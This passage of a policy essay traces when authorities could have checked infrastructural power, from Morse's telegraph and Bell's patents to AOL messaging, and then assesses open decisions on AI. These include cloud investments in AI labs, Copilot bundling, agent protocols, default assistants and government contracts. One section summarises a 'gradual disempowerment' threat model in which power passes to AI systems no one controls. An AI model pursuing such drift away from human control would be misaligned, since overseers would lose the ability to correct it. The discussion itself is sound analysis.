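The accounts of a forty-mile line poorly predicted what a network would earn, because each new city gives existing customers another place to send messages. By June 1846, lines ran from New York to Boston, Buffalo, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington. Congress had the authority to act, an offer at a stated price and a written warning, which makes this case a grade 5. It decided based on expected revenue, so the case is also a missed decision point in the strict sense.

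It is less certain that buying Morse's patents would have changed the outcome. They did not cover every kind of telegraph, and companies using other designs were soon building their own lines, so Congress would have had to restrict those companies too. A government that carried everyone's telegrams could also have read them.

In 1866, the year Western Union absorbed its two largest rivals, Congress gave itself a second chance. A new law let telegraph companies build along public roads and across public land if they agreed that after five years the government could buy them out at a price set by five appraisers. Western Union's *A Letter to the Postmaster-General*, written in 1873 to oppose such a purchase, lists the later bills for a government telegraph, none of which had passed. One committee even used the purchase clause to argue against a milder step, setting up a competing government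 line. It said that doing so before the right to buy took effect would be unfair, because it would lower the value of property the government had agreed to pay for.

By then the price was far higher. Postmaster General John Creswell estimated that duplicating the country's telegraph system would cost $11.88 million, while Western Union said the existing companies were worth at least $50 million. Both had reasons to skew their estimates. Even the lower figure is about 119 times what Morse had asked, though it would have paid for a national network, while Morse was offering an invention and the right to build one.

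President Woodrow Wilson put the telegraph and telephone under the Postmaster General during the First World War. The Postmaster General pleaded to keep the telegraph afterwards, but Congress returned it to its owners in July 1919. By then, the question of public control had clearly been raised.

### The Bell patents and the open telephone line

Economists have measured the effects of one intervention against the telephone monopoly. In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, whose Bell System ran most American telephone service and made its own equipment, for shutting out other equipment makers. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. Bell kept its equipment business but had to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

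*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) estimates the decree's effect on later inventions that built on Bell's. A new patent cites the earlier patents it draws on, so citations to Bell's patents give a rough count of these inventions. Those citations might have risen anyway because the whole field was growing, so the paper compares Bell's patents with similar ones from other companies, which the decree did not affect. Any extra rise in citations to Bell's patents is the estimate of the decree's effect.

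The 2017 working paper by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues put that extra rise in later inventions building on Bell patents at 17 per cent, with most of it coming from young and small companies. A reader's summary on AcaWiki, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, says the comparison covered the five years after the decree. The published version of the paper describes the increase as lasting, but found it only outside telecommunications.

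This result makes the decree hard to call a simple success, because the lawsuit was about telecommunications equipment. A likely explanation is that a free patent was of little use to a company with nobody to sell to, since Bell still ran most of the telephone network and bought from its own factories. The decree came decades too late to open the telephone business, but it came early for industries that were only starting to use Bell's inventions, such as the transistor.

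The estimate is also limited because citations count patents, not products or lower prices, and because a matched patent can differ from Bell's in ways the matching missed. It is still far better evidence than we have for almost any other decision in these histories, because it measures what happened against what would probably have happened without the decision.

#### Carterfone and the Computer Inquiries

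The telephone network itself opened later, through a ruling by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American communications. AT&T had let customers attach only equipment that it supplied. Thomas Carter, a Texan businessman, sold the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to the telephone network. In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's ban and ruled that customers could attach devices that did not harm the network.

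AT&T then required anyone using outside equipment to connect it through a protective device, which AT&T supplied for a fee. Apple responded to a similar order in a similar way, by charging 27 per cent on outside payments. In the second half of the 1970s the FCC replaced the protective-device requirement with a public technical standard, after which people could plug in any approved answering machine, fax machine or modem.

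In 1966, when few businesses sent data over telephone lines, the FCC opened the first of three proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries. It wanted to know whether telephone companies could use their control of the lines to take over data processing. Its 1971 decision required the larger telephone companies to keep any data processing business in a separate company. In 1980 it decided to regulate basic transmission but not the "enhanced" services built on top of it. AT&T had to offer transmission to outside providers of enhanced services on the same terms as to its own subsidiary.

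Of these cases, this one comes closest to an authority asking about infrastructural power before that power existed. The regulator identified the bottleneck, correctly guessed which market it might affect, and wrote a rule that did not depend on predicting who would win.

Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) credits the 1956 decree and equal access to telephone lines with helping the internet to grow. That is plausible, since early users dialled in over ordinary lines. But nobody has measured the effects of Carterfone or the Computer Inquiries as Watzinger and colleagues did for the patents, and we can't observe how the American internet would have grown under a closed telephone network.

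Openness also did not last by itself or spread to the next layer. Companies that grew up on the open internet built the search engines and app stores described earlier. The old AT&T broke up after a 1982 antitrust settlement, but Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) notes that it has since largely reassembled through mergers. The paper concludes that "scale won" after the 1996 law that was supposed to bring competition to telecommunications.

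### Instant messaging: a danger that never came

In January 2001 the FCC approved the merger of America Online (AOL), the largest American internet provider, with Time Warner, which owned cable networks, films and television channels. AOL also ran the most popular instant-messaging services and had repeatedly blocked other companies' users from exchanging messages with its own. The FCC worried that everyone would end up on AOL's network because their friends used it, and that AOL would then dominate video messaging over Time Warner's cables as well.

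William Kennard, the FCC's chairman at the time, said the goal was "to make sure no one company dominates it", as Computerworld New Zealand's *Competitors say instant messaging decision little help* reported. The FCC left AOL's existing text messaging alone. But AOL could not add streaming video over its own broadband lines until it did one of three things:

- adopt a recognised technical standard that let different companies' systems exchange messages;
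- sign a contract to connect with one significant competitor, followed by two more within 180 days;
- show by "clear and convincing evidence" that circumstances had changed enough to make the condition unnecessary.

If AOL did none of these, the condition would expire after five years.

AOL took the third route in April 2003, and the FCC lifted the condition that summer. According to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003), AOL's share of instant messaging fell from 100 per cent in June 1999, just before Yahoo and Microsoft launched their services, to 61.5 per cent in December 2000 and 58.5 per cent in February 2003. The majority reasoned that the leader's share should rise as a tipping market grows, but AOL's had fallen.

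The FCC also considered a survey finding that a fifth of AOL's users had a second messaging service. The majority contrasted this with typewriters, citing Paul David's article on QWERTY. A typewriter buyer normally chooses one machine and has to keep using it, whereas someone with two messaging programs can move freely between them. Whether users can easily use competing services side by side is worth checking for any platform, and it helps explain why messaging did not become entrenched as search defaults and cloud databases did.

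The Associated Press' *FCC to allow AOL to add video features to instant-messaging software* (2003) reported that the vote was three to two, with both Democrats dissenting. The dissenters pointed out that AOL still had more users than all its competitors combined, and that its share had barely changed since the merger. They thought the majority had failed to hold AOL to its burden of proof. Gerald Faulhaber and David Farber, two professors who had advised the FCC on the merger, also urged caution, though they accepted that two stable competitors made the market less likely to tip toward a single provider.

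Michael Powell, who became chairman in 2001, had opposed the condition from the start. Datamation's *FCC to lift AOL video IM ban* quotes his complaint that the condition covered "a product that does not as yet exist". In 2003 he noted that neither Yahoo nor Microsoft, the companies it was supposed to help, had asked to keep it.

The timing of AOL's decline supports Powell on one point. AOL lost 38.5 percentage points in the eighteen months before the merger decision and only 3 in the twenty-six months after it, so competition had weakened AOL before the condition could have had any effect. AOL never dominated video messaging, and it closed its messenger in 2017.

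The condition may have helped. While it lasted, Yahoo and Microsoft offered video chat and AOL could not do so over its own broadband lines. *Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell* called this a harm to consumers because it kept out a third competitor. But someone trying to keep the market from tipping might want the challengers to have a two-year head start. The condition did not produce the open messaging it was meant to encourage, and a coalition of AOL's rivals had doubted from the beginning that it would.

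The FCC's mistake did fairly little harm. One company went without one feature on part of its network for about two and a half years. The harm was limited because the FCC had written down in advance what evidence would change its mind, and had set an expiry date in case nobody produced any.

### How common false alarms are

One case cannot show how often early action turns out to be unnecessary. The largest attempt to find out comes from public health and the environment. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case histories, all of them about warnings that officials had ignored. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary early action and received none they thought suitable. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), tried to provide some.

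In their chapter of that volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies, then national ones, then the scientific journals.

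| What the alleged false alarm turned out to be | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| A real risk | 28 |
| Still undecided | 32 |
| An alarm on which regulators never acted | 11 |
| Harmless in one respect but risky in another | 7 |
| A trade-off, where reducing one risk raised another | 6 |
| A genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms involved a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiated food, extra maize planted in 1971 for fear of a crop disease, and the swine flu vaccinations of 1976.

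The vaccinations did the most damage. After twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease. One expert adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but the committee never discussed this properly. Its members had reason to hurry because a flu epidemic in 1957 had arrived before most of the vaccine was in use. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong given what people knew at the time.

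They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count supports only the narrower claim that most of the examples critics cite are bad ones. It does not show how often false alarms occur, because it covers only 88 cases that critics called false alarms, and nobody has counted all the precautionary measures that regulators took. The count also leaves 32 cases undecided. If all of those activities proved harmless and regulators had acted on every one, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36.

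Classifying the cases takes judgement too, as Hansen and Tickner acknowledge. Their table lists monosodium glutamate, a common flavouring, as a real risk, which will surprise some readers. More sceptical researchers might have classified some cases differently.

The bigger difficulty is applying the result to companies. Regulating saccharin doesn't change how harmful it is, so scientists can keep testing it afterward. But a company's power depends partly on how it is regulated, so if a regulator acts and no monopoly appears, the danger may have been imaginary or the action may have worked. By Hansen and Tickner's standard, the AOL condition would probably belong with the undecided cases. False alarms about market power may therefore be common but almost impossible to confirm.

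### Four technologies with different endings

Another way to reduce selection bias is to compare similar technologies that turned out differently. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) compared four kinds of software that promised to act for their users: ad blockers, systems that recommend videos and posts, automated investment advisers and spam filters. They chose the four to cover a range of outcomes, from lasting community control to none, and traced each through the published research. They wanted to learn what might happen to AI agents and the protocols that connect them.

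Whether people can still organise to challenge how software works is a separate question from whether it works well, and spam filtering shows the difference. In the late 1990s volunteers ran public lists of addresses that sent spam. Anyone who ran a mail server could use the lists, and people argued in open forums about which addresses to include. From the mid-2000s spammers took over networks of infected home computers, and large email providers responded with filters that learned from their own customers' mail. Much less spam reached inboxes, but a small organisation whose newsletters disappear now has little way of finding out why. The main industry forum that sets good practice restricts its membership and keeps its proceedings private.

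#### Chrome and the ad blockers

Ad blockers began in a similar way, with public lists of advertising addresses that volunteers maintained. Anyone who disliked the volunteers' decisions could copy a list and change it. The blockers ran as extensions, small programs that users add to a browser, so they could do only what the browser allowed.

In 2019 Google announced Manifest V3, a new system for extensions in its Chrome browser that restricted how ad blockers could work without banning any of them. Under the old system, an extension could examine each request a web page made and decide on the spot whether to block it. Under the new one, an extension gives Chrome a limited number of blocking rules in advance, and Chrome applies them.

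Google argued that the old system let malicious extensions see and alter everything a user loaded, and that a browser can apply a prepared list faster than it can consult an outside program. Both are reasonable engineering arguments. The blockers' lists also had faults. One study found that about 90 per cent of the rules in the main list went unused in normal browsing.

But the change also affected what people may block in their own browsers, and who decides. Google had a stake in both, because it earns most of its money from advertising. Gamba and colleagues call this depoliticisation, which means presenting a disputed choice in technical terms so that it no longer looks like a choice. Anyone who objects first has to convince others that there was something to decide. The result fits what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision, though the people in charge did not need to keep anyone quiet.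 They could discuss security and speed in public for years without anyone having the authority to rule on what people may block or who decides.

Developers disagree about how much blocking power Chrome's users lost. Mozilla kept the old system in Firefox, where uBlock Origin, a popular blocker, still works fully. It has the same volunteers and filter lists in both browsers, so the difference comes from the browser. Users can switch to Firefox, but it has only a small share of browsing, and one person's switch doesn't change Chrome's rules.

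#### Why formal channels mattered

Gamba and colleagues draw three conditions for lasting challenge from the four histories. Outsiders must be able to see enough to judge the software, they must be able to run an alternative on systems the company does not control, and whoever makes the rules must provide a way to contest them.

| | Outsiders could judge it | They could run an alternative | They could contest the rules | Result |
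| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ad blockers | Yes | Yes, but now less so in Chrome | Yes for the volunteers' lists, no for Chrome | Challenge survives outside Chrome |
| Spam filters | At first | At first | At first | Better inboxes, no organised challenge |
| Recommendation systems | No | No | No | Challenge never formed |
| Investment advisers | Yes, after EU rules in 2018 | No | Yes, through regulators | Partly reopened |

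Automated investment advisers are the best test of formal channels because their industry already had regulators when they appeared. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposes a rule on whose interests an adviser must serve, it has to publish the proposal and accept comments. Opponents can then challenge the rule in court, and the SEC can revise it later. This process doesn't guarantee a good rule, but it keeps it clear that there is a choice to make, and it requires the SEC to reply to objections. Chrome's users and the senders of lost newsletters had no comparable process.

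The companies adapted, however, by moving their discretion into the design of their risk questionnaires and default investments. EU rules that took effect in 2018 made advisers show how they assessed a customer's appetite for risk. Studies from around that time found that some questionnaires included questions that had no effect on the result, and that some platforms gave the same risk label to very different portfolios. In the United States, the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest in the algorithms, then withdrew them in 2025 after the industry objected.

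The evidence for formal channels is weaker than Gamba and colleagues suggest in their summary, which says that user-aligned software proved more durable where such channels existed. The most durable example they found, uBlock Origin on Firefox, survived because there was a second browser. In finance, formal channels kept the dispute going, but the companies still won much of it.

#### What four chosen cases cannot prove

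Gamba and colleagues picked their cases knowing how each had ended and drew the three conditions from those same cases, so the conditions were bound to fit. A proper test would require someone to grade the conditions for technologies the researchers had not studied, without knowing how each case ended, and then check whether the grades predicted the outcomes.

Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of three conditions. In spam filtering all three failed at about the same time, and recommendation systems never had any of them, so we can't tell from either history which one mattered most. Chrome and Firefox are the only pair that differs in one condition and is roughly the same in the other two. Gamba and colleagues concede that the cases also can't settle whether cleaner inboxes required giving up public control of the filters. Spammers had become much more sophisticated, and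 the volunteers' lists might have failed against them no matter how openly people ran them.

All four histories come from the United States and Europe, where anyone who wanted to object could turn to courts, regulators and campaign groups. Gamba and colleagues say what would count against their argument, such as a case where a company controlled the systems, the data and the goals, and people still reversed this easily. AOL's messaging network may be a partial example. AOL ran the servers, held the list of users and decided who could connect. Users had no way to challenge its rules, but its hold weakened within a few years because they could install a second program.

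## Decisions about AI that are still open

Hindsight cannot distort the judgement of a decision that is still open, because its result is not yet known. But the outcome test is harder to apply, because the results of both acting and waiting have to be forecast. How long a decision about AI is likely to stay open also matters, and researchers disagree about that.

### Whether AI power builds up in the same way

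*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their own societies through many small, sensible steps, without any AI system seizing power. Today, economies and states serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because both need people's work. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive. That reason would weaken if AI did most of the work and most tax came from its profits.

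This result can come about even if nobody wants it. A company that has a person check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to do, which leaves fewer skilled people to hire and makes AI the only practical choice.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that one part of society cannot easily fix problems in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, the payments replace lost wages, but citizens then depend on the state for money while the state depends less on them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on influencing the law.

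This is gradual accretion, but much of the power could pass to AI systems that no one in particular controls, whereas Google and Apple hold the power that their search engine and app store gave them. The means of acting late could also weaken. American courts were still able to act against Google's default contracts many years after the FTC's lawyers first objected. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that passes the authority test because it keeps the legal right to switch off an AI system, but fails the instrument test because it has no workable alternative to that system.

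Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises these scenarios because the societies in them slide towards catastrophe almost without resistance, and every feedback loop makes things worse. Real people organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they struck over AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ.

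The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that the pressures on each part of society spread to the others. But they don't establish how strong resistance would be, so we can't tell from the scenario which side would win. Jedlička doesn't settle this either, and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt.

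If Kulveit and colleagues are right, decision points close early and with little notice, and other institutions may be unable to make up for a missed one. Jedlička's view implies that some will reopen when people rebel, and that a choice may become fixed in one country while it stays open in another. This offers little comfort, because nobody can plan around a rebellion without knowing when it will happen.

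Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take AI's potential seriously but expect its effects to arrive more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that the pace of transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI's capabilities improve. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials. If they are right, many decision points will stay open well after the technology is ready, because hospitals, banks and ministries take time to reorganise.

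An organisation that takes five years to build its work around one supplier may need just as long to leave that supplier. Contracts can also decide which companies dominate a market before most customers arrive, as deals to set the default search engine on phones may have done in mobile search.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers how governments' ability to restrain AI development could shrink as hardware spreads and algorithms improve. Barnett warns that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return arrives, and recommends steps that impose a fairly small burden now and preserve that ability. For the cases below, dating a choice by the contract, rule or habit that will settle it is safer than dating it by a forecast of AI's capabilities.

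### Investments that cross no threshold

Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2019 and later raised its commitment to about $13 billion. British merger law recognises three levels of power over another company: material influence over its policy, control in practice, and a controlling stake. Moving up a level can count as a new merger.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority began looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and decided in March 2025 that it could not review the partnership as a merger. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and had not gained control since. Microsoft had therefore crossed the lowest threshold for merger review when OpenAI was a research company with little to sell, and its much larger later investments did not take it past a higher one.

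The CMA could not review Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic, the maker of Claude, for a different reason. It found in September 2024 that Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and that the two companies did not meet the market-share test. Amazon announced another $4 billion investment two months later.

Parliament has narrowed this gap. Since January 2025, the CMA has been able to review some deals in which the buyer has at least a third of a market and more than £350 million of British turnover, even if the other company sells very little. AWS's share of cloud infrastructure might meet the one-third threshold. The CMA would still have to show that an investment gave Amazon at least material influence.

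In January 2025, US FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had gained rights to a share of the laboratories' revenue and, in some cases, to be consulted on their decisions. The laboratories had agreed to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' computing services. If a laboratory receives $4 billion and must spend $3 billion of it with the investor, a rival cloud provider cannot win that $3 billion even by offering lower prices. Staff warned that such terms could make it harder for laboratories to switch cloud providers, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

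The partnerships have become less exclusive since then. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Days later, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS. Microsoft then agreed to invest in Anthropic, and in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Each laboratory now depends less on a single cloud company, but Amazon and Microsoft each have stakes in both laboratories, which compete with each other. A regulator that reviews one deal at a time will struggle to judge that pattern.

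The FTC can challenge a minority investment, so it passes the authority test. But it is doubtful that this instrument would work, because the FTC would have to convince a court that a particular stake harms competition in a market that keeps changing. There is also a good case for leaving the deals alone, since training leading models costs billions of dollars and few investors can supply both the money and the computers. If regulators had blocked Amazon's investment, Anthropic might have become a weaker competitor to OpenAI.

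### AI inside workplace software

Microsoft has been the main supplier of business software in Britain for decades and is now building its AI assistant, Copilot, into programs that office workers already use. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) called the spread of AI into workplace tools "a pivotal moment for the sector". When it opened its investigation in May, the CMA said Microsoft's business software had more than 15 million commercial users, and asked whether bundling, default settings or poor connections with other products limited their choices.

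In October the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the proposal covers Microsoft's position in PC operating systems, office suites, security software, server operating systems and databases. The CMA is still investigating whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether Copilot's rivals can compete on equal terms.

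The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the legal deadline for a final decision. Designation would not change any contract by itself, and it does not imply wrongdoing, as Ingham explains in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (2026). In earlier investigations, the CMA published a roadmap of possible measures alongside its proposed decision. When it set out the timetable for this investigation, it had not agreed when to publish a roadmap, according to its *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026).

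Meanwhile, businesses will keep renewing their licences. A company that signs a three-year agreement including Copilot in early 2027 may not seriously compare assistants again until 2030, so for that company the renewal matters more than the CMA's deadline.

An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) supported the CMA's lines of inquiry in June and pointed to the Microsoft licences that include Copilot Chat at no extra charge. A competitor has an interest in saying so, but *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) also lists a parish council among those whose concerns reached the CMA.

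The case passes the authority test if the CMA designates Microsoft, and the instrument has a precedent. Slack, a workplace messaging company, complained to the European Commission in 2020 that Microsoft had tied its Teams software to Office. The Commission did not accept commitments from Microsoft until 2025, and five years is long enough for an office to settle on one program.

Microsoft disagrees with the proposal and told Ingham's publication that all its products, including Copilot, are open and work alongside competing services. The CMA's own March paper partly supports this, since it lists business products from OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Copilot, as already becoming commonplace. A bundled assistant also saves a small organisation from having to choose and pay for another one.

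AI might make Microsoft's older products, such as Excel, easier to leave, for instance by rewriting the small programs that companies have built into their spreadsheets. But an AI assistant such as Copilot becomes more useful as a company connects it to more of its mail, files and calendars, so it could become harder to leave.

### The protocols that connect agents

AI agents need connectors to use other software, such as a calendar or a shop's ordering system. Without a common standard, ten agents and fifty services would need 500 connectors, one for each pair. A standard reduces that to sixty, one for each agent and each service. Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, in late 2024, and the major AI providers adopted it within a year.

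Anthropic later gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Gamba and colleagues, whose histories of ad blockers and spam filters appeared earlier, object that platform companies fill the foundation's governing board, while user organisations and public-interest groups have no formal standing. Seemingly technical rules about how an agent proves it has its user's permission can determine which agents a service accepts and what those agents may do.

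The objection may overstate the board's power. When Anthropic donated the protocol, its maintainers announced that the board would handle budgets, membership and new projects, while the protocol's team would keep control of its technical direction. This arrangement limits the board's power, but it does not give users a vote.

The board and its member companies have the authority and the means to change these choices, since they could add seats for users or set up a formal way to challenge decisions. They face no deadline. Gamba and colleagues think the choices are still open because companies have not yet built them deeply into their systems, and each large service that adopts the protocol makes a later change more expensive.

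The argument for waiting is fairly strong here. A shared protocol makes it easier to replace one agent with another, and more committees might slow urgent security fixes. Anyone may also copy and change the specification, though a copy is of little use unless banks, shops and other services support it.

### Default assistants on phones

A Google executive testified in 2025 that the company had begun paying Samsung to preinstall Gemini, its AI assistant. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would help power a new version of Siri, Apple's assistant. These deals resemble the early ones that set default search engines, but an assistant needs more access to the phone than a search box does. Only the maker of the operating system can let it read what is on the screen or answer when someone holds down a button.

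Authorities have taken notice of default AI assistants on phones much earlier than they did of default search engines. The American ruling on Google's search defaults also covers Gemini, and it limits default agreements to one year, so phone makers can regularly choose again. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what access to Android's features Google must give competing AI services. Authorities therefore have the power to act, the legal means to do it and knowledge of the problem.

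The outcome is less certain. By October 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users without being the default assistant on any major phone, which is good evidence that people will seek out an assistant they like. That might change once assistants mostly act inside other apps, where a downloaded assistant has fewer permissions than the default one. Apple's arrangement also suggests that the phone maker could end up with the power, because if Siri keeps its name and appearance, Apple can replace Gemini with another company's model and many users will not notice.

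### Agents that hold users' accounts

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that they became available on 2 December to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

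Reconnecting twenty accounts to a new agent might take an afternoon. Replacing what the old agent had learned, such as which invoices its user always queries, would be harder. EU data protection law lets people take away data they have provided, but under official guidance this right does not cover conclusions a company has drawn from the data. Data portability is therefore a doubtful way to make switching easier until legislators or the companies themselves extend it to an agent's memory.

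Other platforms can also limit what agents do. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. If shops and banks can refuse agents they dislike, they may end up deciding which agents stay in use.

Intervening now could easily repeat the AOL false alarm. The products are new, nobody knows which will last, and a user can connect the same accounts to two of them, much as people once ran two messaging programs. An agent could even help its user switch to a competitor by exporting its own notes, if its maker allows it. Makers have the least reason to allow this once they have many users to lose.

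### Governments as customers

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to American federal agencies at $1 for the first year. The offers resemble the free credits that cloud providers give start-ups, and the first renewal is the time to ask what leaving would cost. The magazine *Business Matters* reported in October 2026 that HMRC, the British tax authority, had given the software company Salesforce a 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services. Britain deliberately kept its early cloud contracts short, so a 15-year term is a big change, though how much it matters will depend on the exit terms.

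The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that dependence on a supplier can worry a government for reasons other than price. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. That period is a rough measure of how hard it was to stop using the products after only a short time.

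A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

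Neither court had to decide how many AI suppliers the military needs. The majority's reasoning could apply to any company that keeps updating its models after selling them. Excluding one supplier also leaves the Pentagon more dependent on the others. Congress or the Pentagon could require important systems to work with models from at least two companies, and test switching between them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends similar precautions, including independent fallback systems and tested transition procedures.

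Such a rule would cost money and slow purchases. Few companies can meet the security requirements for classified work, and a second model that performs worse may be a poor fallback. Models also improve so quickly that an official might reasonably prefer to buy the best one each year, but that works only if the department can switch each year.

In the table, "deciding" means that an authority has noticed the problem and has not yet made up its mind.

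| Case | Who could act | Authority | Instrument | Knowledge | Outcome | Notice | When the choice hardens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud companies' stakes in AI laboratories | FTC, CMA | Passes in the US, depends on the deal in Britain | Doubtful | Passes | Uncertain | 5, provisionally, for the FTC | With each contract; one runs to about 2032 |
| Copilot in workplace software | CMA | Passes if it designates Microsoft | Passes | Passes | Plausible | Deciding | Decision due by 13 February 2027; licences renew throughout |
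| Agent protocols | Agentic AI Foundation and its members | Passes | Passes | Passes | Uncertain | 3 | No date; as large services adopt them |
| Default assistants | Phone makers, US court, European Commission | Passes | Passes | Passes | Uncertain | Saw it and acted in part | At yearly renewals in the US |
| Agents that hold accounts | Legislators, the companies | Passes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Uncertain | 3 | No date; as agents learn about their users |
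| Government AI contracts | Purchasing departments, Congress | Passes | Passes | Passes | Plausible for government | Saw the risk from one supplier | At each renewal; HMRC's contract runs to about 2041 |

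## Watching for decision points while dependence is growing

Some open choices about AI come with a date, such as a licence renewal or a legal deadline. Others, such as the rules for agent protocols, have no date, so people can easily put them off until change is hard. A regulator, government department or large customer can set its own dates by measuring dependence regularly and deciding in advance which result will require a decision.

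### The routine

1. Choose the indicators. At least one should measure how many people or organisations depend on the supplier, and at least one should measure how hard the supplier would be to replace.
2. Set a threshold for each indicator before collecting any figures, while nobody knows whose plans it will upset.
3. Name the person who must respond when an indicator crosses its threshold, and set a deadline. That person needs the authority and the budget to act.
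4. Set dates for a full review even if no indicator crosses its threshold, because thresholds only cover dangers that someone thought of.
5. If the decision is not to act, record the reasons and the evidence that would change it.

Suppose a tax office uses one company's AI model to answer letters. It might set a rule that applies once the model drafts more than 40 per cent of replies, or once a practice switch to another model takes more than ten working days. The head of operations would then have sixty days to publish a plan or explain why the office doesn't need one. The explanation might be that two other companies offer a similar model at a similar price, and that the office will look again if either leaves the market. A successor could check that claim in an afternoon, and a historian could give the decision grade 5 without guessing what the head of operations knew.

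### Six indicators

| Indicator | Where the figures come from | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of customers who switch each year | Surveys, suppliers' billing records | Low when customers are stuck, but also when they are happy |
| Time needed to replace the supplier | Drills in which staff move real work elsewhere | Costly, and easy to stage with simple work |
| Concentration of suppliers | Registers of contracts, market surveys | Misses suppliers further down the chain |
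| Tasks that people no longer practise | Work logs, tests without the AI system | Few organisations keep the records |
| What happens in outages | Incident reports, transaction data | Outages are rare and usually short |
| One-sided changes of terms | Dated copies of contracts and price lists | A change may only reflect higher costs |

Fewer than 1 per cent of British cloud customers switch providers each year, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether they are stuck. Their response to a change in terms can help show this. For example, if a supplier raises its price by a fifth, a comparable rival doesn't, and almost nobody leaves, the customers are probably stuck.

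Drills give better evidence of replacement time than estimates do, because an estimate includes only the steps that someone remembered. A bank might expect to move its fraud checks to another AI model in two weeks. In the drill, connecting the new model might take a day, but checking its error rates might take six weeks. The drill should involve important work, since a team that can choose what to move will probably choose something easy.

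Concentration figures can mislead when they count only direct suppliers. Ten banks might buy AI tools from five companies, with each company supplying two banks. If four of those companies build their tools on the same model, eight of the ten banks depend on whoever runs that model.

The loss of human practice is the hardest to measure. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, describe how an organisation could lose it by designing its work around a model's outputs, cutting staff, and letting its procedures for unusual cases deteriorate. They suggest measuring what share of actions AI tools start and how often people override them. Their paper is theoretical and has no data. A low override rate is also ambiguous, because the tool may be good or the reviewers may be approving everything. One way to tell which is to plant known errors among the cases and count how many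 the reviewers catch.

Automation accounted for 39 per cent of task-oriented interactions on Anthropic's Claude.ai in August 2025, up from 27 per cent that January, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). This suggests that people are delegating more whole tasks, but not that they can no longer do those tasks themselves.

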